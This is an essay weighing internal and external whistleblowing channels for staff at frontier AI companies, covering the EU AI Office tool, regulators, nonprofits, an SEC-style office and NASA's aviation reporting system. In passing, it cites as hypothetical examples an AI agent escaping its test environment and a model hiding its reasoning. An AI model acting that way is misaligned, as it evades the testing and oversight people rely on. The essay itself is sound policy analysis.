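Suppose the evaluator who knows about the skipped tests tells her company's head of safety. If he takes her seriously, he can look at the logs and order the tests that afternoon. A regulator would have to find out what the tests were, request the records and wait for the company's lawyers to send them, and by then the model may have launched. An internal channel is therefore usually better when the company is willing to act, but an external one helps when it isn't, or when the evaluator doesn't expect it to act and would otherwise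 say nothing.

The best evidence for internal channels comes from other industries. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more tended to have less legal trouble afterward. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that one standard deviation more use (roughly the gap between a typical company and one that gets more reports than five in six of its peers) was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% lower settlement costs. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018), a summary of their work, concludes that a company with many reports doesn't necessarily have more problems, because its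 managers may simply hear about them sooner.

These effects are modest, and the reports may not have caused them, since a well-run company probably has both a trusted hotline and fewer lawsuits. The reports were about matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, which are easier to investigate than a model's hidden abilities.

Companies with active internal reporting systems had fewer whistleblower reports to regulators, according to FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, an interview with Welch. This doesn't establish that a good internal channel makes an external one unnecessary, because all the companies were publicly traded and their staff could take a securities problem to the SEC throughout. The study compared stronger and weaker internal channels only where an external one already existed, so it can't show how seriously managers would have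 treated internal reports if staff had had nowhere else to go.

An external channel therefore looks like a poor replacement for an internal one. Offering both is more promising, but it could still backfire. Some staff might report externally a problem that their manager would have fixed the same day, and a company might neglect its own channel because another exists.

### The recipients that exist now

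Insiders can already take a concern to several outside recipients. A good recipient would be independent of the company, understand AI, protect the insider's identity and have the power to act on the concern. No existing recipient clearly meets all four criteria.

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, comes closest to a dedicated external channel. People with a professional connection to the developer of such a model can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, launched at the end of November 2025, to report violations of the act anonymously, in any EU language, and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask them further questions without learning who they are. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can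 use the tool.

AIWI had pushed for a central mailbox of this kind. Koch said on The Cognitive Revolution that without one, each member state would run its own reporting office, and that this arrangement had worked badly even for simpler matters such as accounting fraud.

The European Commission's description doesn't require users to live in the EU, so an engineer in San Francisco could probably send a report. But European law probably wouldn't stop her American employer from dismissing her for it. She also needs to pick the right form, because the AI Office's separate page for public complaints, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, requires a name and contact details.

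The AI Office can act on what it learns, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began only in August 2026 on the act's original timetable, so they have almost no track record.

For staff in California, the most obvious recipient of a report is the state's Attorney General, who can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. It is unclear whether the office would understand a technical report. Koch said it would be "tough" for an interpretability researcher (someone who studies what happens inside a model) to explain to an attorney general a finding that confuses even her. Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California on frontier AI, suggested that reports could go to a company's board or a designated government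 entity, but did not choose between them.

Nonprofits such as Psst, the Signals Network and the Government Accountability Project don't answer to the companies, and they can put insiders in touch with free legal help. But they can't demand documents or stop a launch. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, describe AI accountability groups as new, fragmented and underfunded. They note that when Anthropic sought outside help with the dangers of its Mythos model, it chose 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations, but no accountability group. Amber Scorah co-founded Psst, and she and Petras want such groups to have more influence, so they are not neutral. But people who run nonprofits have little reason to exaggerate how weak their field is.

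Sharing confidential files with a nonprofit also carries a legal risk. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only when the recipient is an official or a lawyer, so an insider who sent the files to a nonprofit's technical adviser might not be immune.

A lawyer is the safest person for an insider to tell, because privilege protects the conversation. But telling a lawyer doesn't warn anyone else about the danger, and the lawyer needs the insider's permission to take the matter further. A lawyer can also help the insider word an internal report. Koch described a Google researcher who happened to use the word "fraud" in internal emails, which later helped bring the case under whistleblower law. Consulting a lawyer about the wording would have been more reliable than chance.

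Journalists can act faster than any government. Podcast host Rob Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that public pressure works because AI companies fear losing the talented staff they depend on, and that there often won't be time to wait for legislation. But a journalist's main power is to publish, and publication can have effects the source doesn't want. When Labenz considered going to the press about GPT-4 in 2022, one of his worries was that news of such a capable model would attract more investment and speed up the AI race. Koch warned that someone who goes public before reporting to the SEC can lose the right to a reward, because the information is no longer new.

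| Recipient | Independence from the company | Knowledge of AI | Protection of identity | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | High | Probably good | Anonymous reports with two-way messages | Documents and fines, for breaches of the AI Act |
| California's Attorney General | High | Probably limited | Keeps covered employees' reports out of public records | Lawsuits and penalties, for breaches of state law |
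| Nonprofits such as Psst | High | Varies | Usually strong | None of their own |
| Lawyers | High, since they work for the insider | Usually limited | Strongest, because of privilege | Can file complaints and lawsuits |
| Journalists | High | Varies | Depends on the journalist | Publicity |

The entries on knowledge of AI are the least certain, because an office's expertise depends on who works there and can change within months.

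### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a new recipient, a central office for the whole AI industry that would receive reports, investigate them and reward the people who made them. Their ten recommendations can be put briefly. The office should:

- pay whistleblowers a large share of any resulting penalty, and the penalties should be high enough to remove the profit from breaking the law;
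- forbid retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence;
- accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, and secure its own computers;
- have enough staff and money to process what it receives;
- advertise itself through press releases and mandatory training, seek public endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and advise people who aren't sure whether they have anything to report.

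The office is modelled on the SEC's whistleblower programme, which recovered over $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023 and pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty. Beri and Baker think AI whistleblowers may need more because they give up such lucrative careers.

However, a percentage of a small penalty is worth little. Thirty percent of California's maximum penalty of $1 million is $300,000, less than a quarter of the $1.25 million in unvested shares that the dismissed employee lost in an earlier example. And if a danger involves no violation of the law, there is no penalty to share. An AI office would have to offer fixed rewards or rely on the moral motives so common in Beri and Baker's cases.

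The paper explicitly covers only how to attract reports, not how to process them, which may be harder for AI. The pending federal whistleblower bill wouldn't fill that gap, because it mainly protects people from retaliation and wouldn't give them a specialist office to report to. The Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September.

### The argument in five steps

The case for adding a dedicated external channel rests on five premises:

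1. Only insiders can see some serious problems.
2. Some of these problems go unreported inside the company, or somebody reports them and the company ignores the report.
3. An external recipient would remove some of the causes.
4. Insiders would use it.
5. The gains would exceed the costs.

The first premise is well supported. Koch gave another example of a problem outsiders would struggle to notice. He said that for three to four weeks after a major release, at least one frontier company had essentially no working monitoring of how people used its model. He named neither the company nor his source, so nobody can check the story, but it is hard to see how anyone outside the company could have discovered such a fault.

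*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A reviewer with access to the test records might discover the skipped tests without a whistleblower. But reviewers see what the company shows them, and they need someone to tell them where to look. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior management. If so, a review would also serve as an external channel.

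Reviewers depend on the company for access, though, which limits their independence. Labenz was helping METR to test GPT-4 when OpenAI dismissed him from its testing programme, and he says someone at the company hinted that this might affect METR's access. That is one person's memory of a conversation, but a reviewer who wants to come back next year has a reason to be careful even if nobody makes a threat.

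### Reports that fail inside the company

Three-quarters of the SEC's award recipients first tried to solve the problem internally, according to the figure most often quoted for the second premise. The share was higher in fiscal 2019, when seven of the eight award recipients had reported their concerns to the company, according to the SEC's *2019 Annual Report Whistleblower Program* (2019).

These people clearly weren't eager to go to a regulator, which is a good reason to strengthen internal channels. In most of their cases the company presumably didn't fix the problem, or the SEC would have had less to penalise. But award recipients are a small and unusual group. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, while 47 people received awards. The SEC can also raise an award for someone who used the company's reporting system, so some people may have reported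 internally partly to get a larger award.

The figure also leaves out people whose companies fixed the problem, and there could be few or many of them. Suppose 1,000 employees report fraud to their companies, which fix 900 of the problems. Of the 100 employees whose problems aren't fixed, 30 go to the SEC and win awards, as do 10 people who never reported internally. Three-quarters of the award recipients would then have reported internally first, and internal reporting would have worked 90% of the time. If the companies had fixed only 100 problems, and 30 of the other 900 employees had won awards, the SEC's figure would be the same.

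So the argument needs only a weak form of the second premise, that some reports fail, and Labenz's case and the warnings at xAI suggest that this is true. The share of reports that fail at frontier companies is unknown, and the value of an external channel depends heavily on that share.

### What an outside recipient could change

An outside recipient could most easily remove the conflict of interest, because the evaluator's report wouldn't go first to lawyers whose job is to defend the company, or to an executive who ordered the team to skip the tests.

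A dedicated external channel could also connect people who don't know about each other, as Psst's matching system does. Wilson and colleagues describe how ten more Boeing employees came forward publicly after the death of Joshua Dean, a whistleblower who had raised concerns about the company's aircraft. Each had seen a hazard, but they didn't know about one another, so none could tell the whole story and Boeing could deal with them one at a time. An internal channel could in theory have connected their reports, but a company has less reason to look for a pattern that would embarrass it. An AI channel that served several companies could also detect that three of them had skipped the same kind of test in the same month, which no internal channel could do.

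Fear would be harder to remove. If a regulator asks the company about one specific test, the managers will know the source is one of the few people who knew about it. A careful recipient could hide the source by requesting the test records for every model the company launched that year. That takes longer, and nonprofits and journalists can't do it because they have no power to demand records.

Korbak's use of unapproved channels was part of the dispute over the October dismissals at OpenAI. Staff who read about his case will want to know in advance that an external channel is permitted. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors, according to the report Hindustan Times republished. A company could name the channel in its whistleblowing policy and promise not to investigate anyone for using it, or a law could do this for every company.

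Some concerns don't suit a formal channel. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that the problem lay deeper than specific rules or laws, in the industry's culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi describes Robinson's worries as fairly mundane and not mainly about human extinction. Robinson had no single violation to report, so it isn't obvious what he could have entered in the EU's form, and public criticism was probably his best option.

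### Why NASA collects pilots' reports

Aviation shows how much it can matter who receives a report. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

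The following year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to collect reports of such near misses. But pilots hesitated to confess their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the system. NASA knows aviation well but doesn't regulate pilots. Since 1976 it has received the reports, removed anything that could identify the people involved, and sent out warnings about the hazards. The FAA pays for the system and, for most unintentional violations, waives the penalty if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days.

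Pilots have sent NASA well over a million reports, which is strong evidence that people will use an outside channel when it is independent, expert and safe. The FAA kept its power to enforce the rules, but NASA now reads the reports first. An AI channel could work the same way. A technical body without enforcement powers would receive the concerns and describe the hazards to a regulator, which would act on them.

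But pilots mostly report their own mistakes and near misses, and their airline usually wants to avoid crashes as much as they do. The AI evaluator is reporting something her company did on purpose to launch sooner. NASA can also hide one pilot among tens of thousands who fly similar routes. To conceal the evaluator's identity, NASA's staff would probably have to remove the name of the test, and readers would then learn only that some company had skipped something.

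NASA's model would therefore work best for reporting the AI equivalent of a near miss, such as an agent that got out of its test environment but did no damage, and less well for reporting misconduct. Companies might even welcome the model, because they could learn from one another's near misses without publicly admitting to them.

Aviation workers who report misconduct rely on a separate law from 2000, which forbids retaliation against people who raise safety concerns with their employer or the government. Wilson and colleagues praise its protection for employees who refuse work they reasonably believe to be illegal, but harshly criticize its enforcement. John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, waited nearly four years for the Labor Department to finish investigating his retaliation complaint. He gave his deposition three years later and died before it was over. Boeing's problems built up even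 though aviation has had internal and external channels for decades, so a channel for AI could likewise exist for years without preventing the failures it was built to catch.

### Whether insiders would use it

Most of the direct survey evidence for the fourth premise comes from one respondent to AIWI's 2025 survey, whom Wilson and colleagues quote. The respondent thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach for urgent and significant concerns, but would "prefer more direct and structured channels if they existed."

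Supporters of an external channel would welcome this comment, but the respondent didn't say that the structured channel should be external. A good internal one might have satisfied them.

Koch reported that people "very strongly" supported having one dedicated reporting channel, but gave no percentage. One respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, wouldn't try to contact the government without knowing the right person or agency. A well-known channel would solve that problem. But every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand a report or act on it, which is a bad sign for a channel run by an ordinary government department. Both results would make sense if staff want a single channel staffed by people who understand AI, but that is a guess.

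As the Amsterdam experiment showed, people also overestimate how readily they would report. Anyone planning an AI channel should expect fewer people to use it than like the idea, though how many fewer is unknown.

Insiders' actions are more encouraging. Some have complained to the SEC, which wasn't set up to handle AI safety, and many have talked to journalists, at some risk and without legal protection. People who will use badly suited channels would probably use a better one. The number of reports received by the EU's tool, which is about a year old, would be much better evidence than any survey, but the Commission doesn't seem to have published it.

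### One hundred insiders

An invented example shows what the size of the benefit depends on. Suppose 100 insiders at frontier companies each notice a different serious problem. Of these, 60% know the internal route, half of those trust it, and 30% of the people who trust it accept the personal risk. The number who report is

100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9.

If the companies raised awareness of the internal route to 90%, with everything else unchanged, 13.5 people would report, which is 4.5 more.

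Now suppose that the companies do nothing, and someone opens an external channel. Of the 91 people who stayed silent, 40% know about it, half of those trust it, and 40% of those accept the risk, which is a little lower because the recipient doesn't employ them. The channel adds

91 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 7.3 reports.

That is more than the awareness campaign adds. But if only 20% of the silent insiders know about the channel, it adds 3.6 reports, fewer than the campaign. The two add the same number when about 25% know about the channel.

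No survey has measured any of these shares at frontier companies. The nearest figure is AIWI's finding that over 90% of respondents couldn't name a whistleblower support organisation. If, similarly, only 10% of the silent insiders knew about a new external channel, it would add fewer than two reports. That is a good reason to spend money on publicity and to expect few reports in the first year or two. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's programme also started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of it.

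The calculation assumes that people who stayed silent internally are as likely as anyone else to know about the external channel, trust it and risk using it, which is doubtful. Of the 91 silent insiders, 40 didn't know about the internal route, 30 knew about it but didn't trust it, and 21 trusted it but found it too risky. If those 21 would find any report too risky, the external channel adds 5.6 reports. If, in addition, the 40 who didn't know about the internal route don't know about the external one, only the 30 who distrusted the company are left, and it adds 2.4. Those 30 might trust an outsider more than most people would. If all of them trusted the external channel, it would add 4.8.

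The example also leaves out people whose internal reports are ignored. If the companies ignored three of the nine original reports, those three people could report again through the external channel. They have already shown they will take a risk, so they may be the channel's most likely users.

Real problems often have more than one witness. Suppose three people know about the skipped tests, and each decides independently. With only the internal channel, each has a 9% chance of reporting, so the chance that at least one of them does is

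1 − 0.91³ ≈ 25%.

If 40% of staff know about the external channel, each of the three colleagues has about a 16% chance of reporting, and the chance that at least one of them does rises to 41%. In practice the three would probably talk to each other, and a frightened colleague could discourage the other two from reporting, or a brave one could persuade them to.

### False alarms

More reports would mean more mistaken ones. The evaluator may not know that another team ran the missing tests, and an outside recipient knows even less about the company than she does. A false alarm could delay a useful product and damage the reputations of people who did nothing wrong.

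The recipient can prevent most of this harm by checking a report before acting on it, but it needs enough staff to do so. Beri and Baker cite a criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sift its tips. With nearly 25,000 tips in a year, each person would have to handle between 500 and 830. An AI channel would probably receive far fewer, since Labenz expects that only a few dozen insiders will ever seriously consider sounding the alarm. Even if the true number is ten times higher, a small team could spend several days on each report. The channel would have to keep the public's complaints separate, as the EU does, or insiders' reports could get lost among thousands of messages about minor chatbot problems.

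Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm to compliance as long as they don't lead to fines. If they often did, companies would expect to be fined whether or not they obeyed the rules and would have less reason to obey them, so careful investigation protects the public as well as the companies. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping its safety tests, and the fine is $25 million. If the office fines 50% of the companies that skip tests and wrongly fines 5% of those that run them, skipping adds 45 percentage points to the risk of a fine. That is an expected cost of $11.25 million, so the company does better to run the tests. But if the office wrongly fines 30% of the companies that run tests, skipping adds only 20 points, or $5 million, and the company saves money by skipping them.

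### Leaks

Any outside recipient can leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for so many companies over two decades, but a frontier company's model weights are worth more to a thief than most corporate files.

Wilson and colleagues reply that whistleblowers have seldom revealed trade secrets, and a report about skipped tests needn't contain any. The hardest case is an opaque new model design like the one that worried Balesni and Korbak, because the design itself is the danger and reporting it would reveal a trade secret.

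The channel could limit the damage by collecting as little information as possible. On its first form, people might state which commitment the company broke and where the records are, and be told not to attach files. A recipient with legal powers could then get the evidence directly from the company. The channel's staff could also take the precautions that Homewood and colleagues suggest for reviewers, such as logging which files each person opens and keeping sensitive documents in a supervised room.

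The risk an external channel poses to a company's secrets depends on what insiders would do without it. If the respondent who favoured journalists uses the channel instead, the risk goes down. Labenz said that if he hadn't had knowledgeable friends to consult about GPT-4, he might have gone to the press, which he thinks would have been the wrong decision. The risk goes up only when someone who would have stayed silent, or told a manager, sends confidential material outside the company.

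### Expertise and power

A channel staffed by people who don't understand AI could be worse than none, because insiders would take a risk for nothing and the company could say that the authorities had looked into the matter. Specialist regulators can fail this way too. Harry Markopolos, one of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, spent years telling the SEC that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud, and explained the mathematics. The SEC missed it until Madoff confessed in 2008.

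How much expertise the recipient needs depends on the report. An ordinary lawyer can compare a published safety framework with a list of completed tests, but judging whether a strange result means that a model is hiding its reasoning takes a specialist. Koch says many insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind believe that their company would fix an obvious safety gap, and that some regulator would understand the problem if it didn't, but that they are much less confident about grey areas. A channel without specialists would therefore help most with the obvious problems, where staff need it least.

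An official channel could hire specialists, although frontier companies pay far more than governments do. It could also find independent experts for each question, as AIWI's Third Opinion already does. If those experts signed confidentiality agreements, they could see facts that Third Opinion's experts can't.

Even an expert recipient may lack the power to stop anything. Wiblin reports that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and took it to a single court in Washington. Any order to halt training would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans. Wiblin is a critic describing a leaked text that may change, but if a similar bill passed, a regulator with a convincing insider report might still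 be unable to act in time. Enforcement can also weaken without any change in the law. The SEC paid whistleblowers less in fiscal 2025 than before (Sadoudi, 2026, *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*), though the amount can fall because a year had fewer large cases.

The channel wouldn't need much power to be worth its cost. Suppose it employs 20 people and costs $5 million a year. If a serious AI accident would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold in California's law, the channel would pay for itself by reducing the yearly chance of such an accident by half a percentage point. It could plausibly do that just by making sure a company's directors hear about a skipped test before launch. But the money would be wasted if nobody used the channel or listened to it.

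Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests a way to get answers without formal powers. Writing about a hypothetical AI project run by the US government, she argues that a channel for dissent should resolve concerns, not just record them. Each dissenter would stay anonymous while a surrogate argued the case. At a private company, the surrogate could work for the external channel, ask the head of safety why the tests were missing, and bring the answer back to the evaluator. If a better test had replaced them, the evaluator could drop the matter without anyone learning her name. The company would have to agree to answer, though, and the companies most likely to agree are those whose internal channels already work fairly well. At other companies, the surrogate would need a law requiring a reply.
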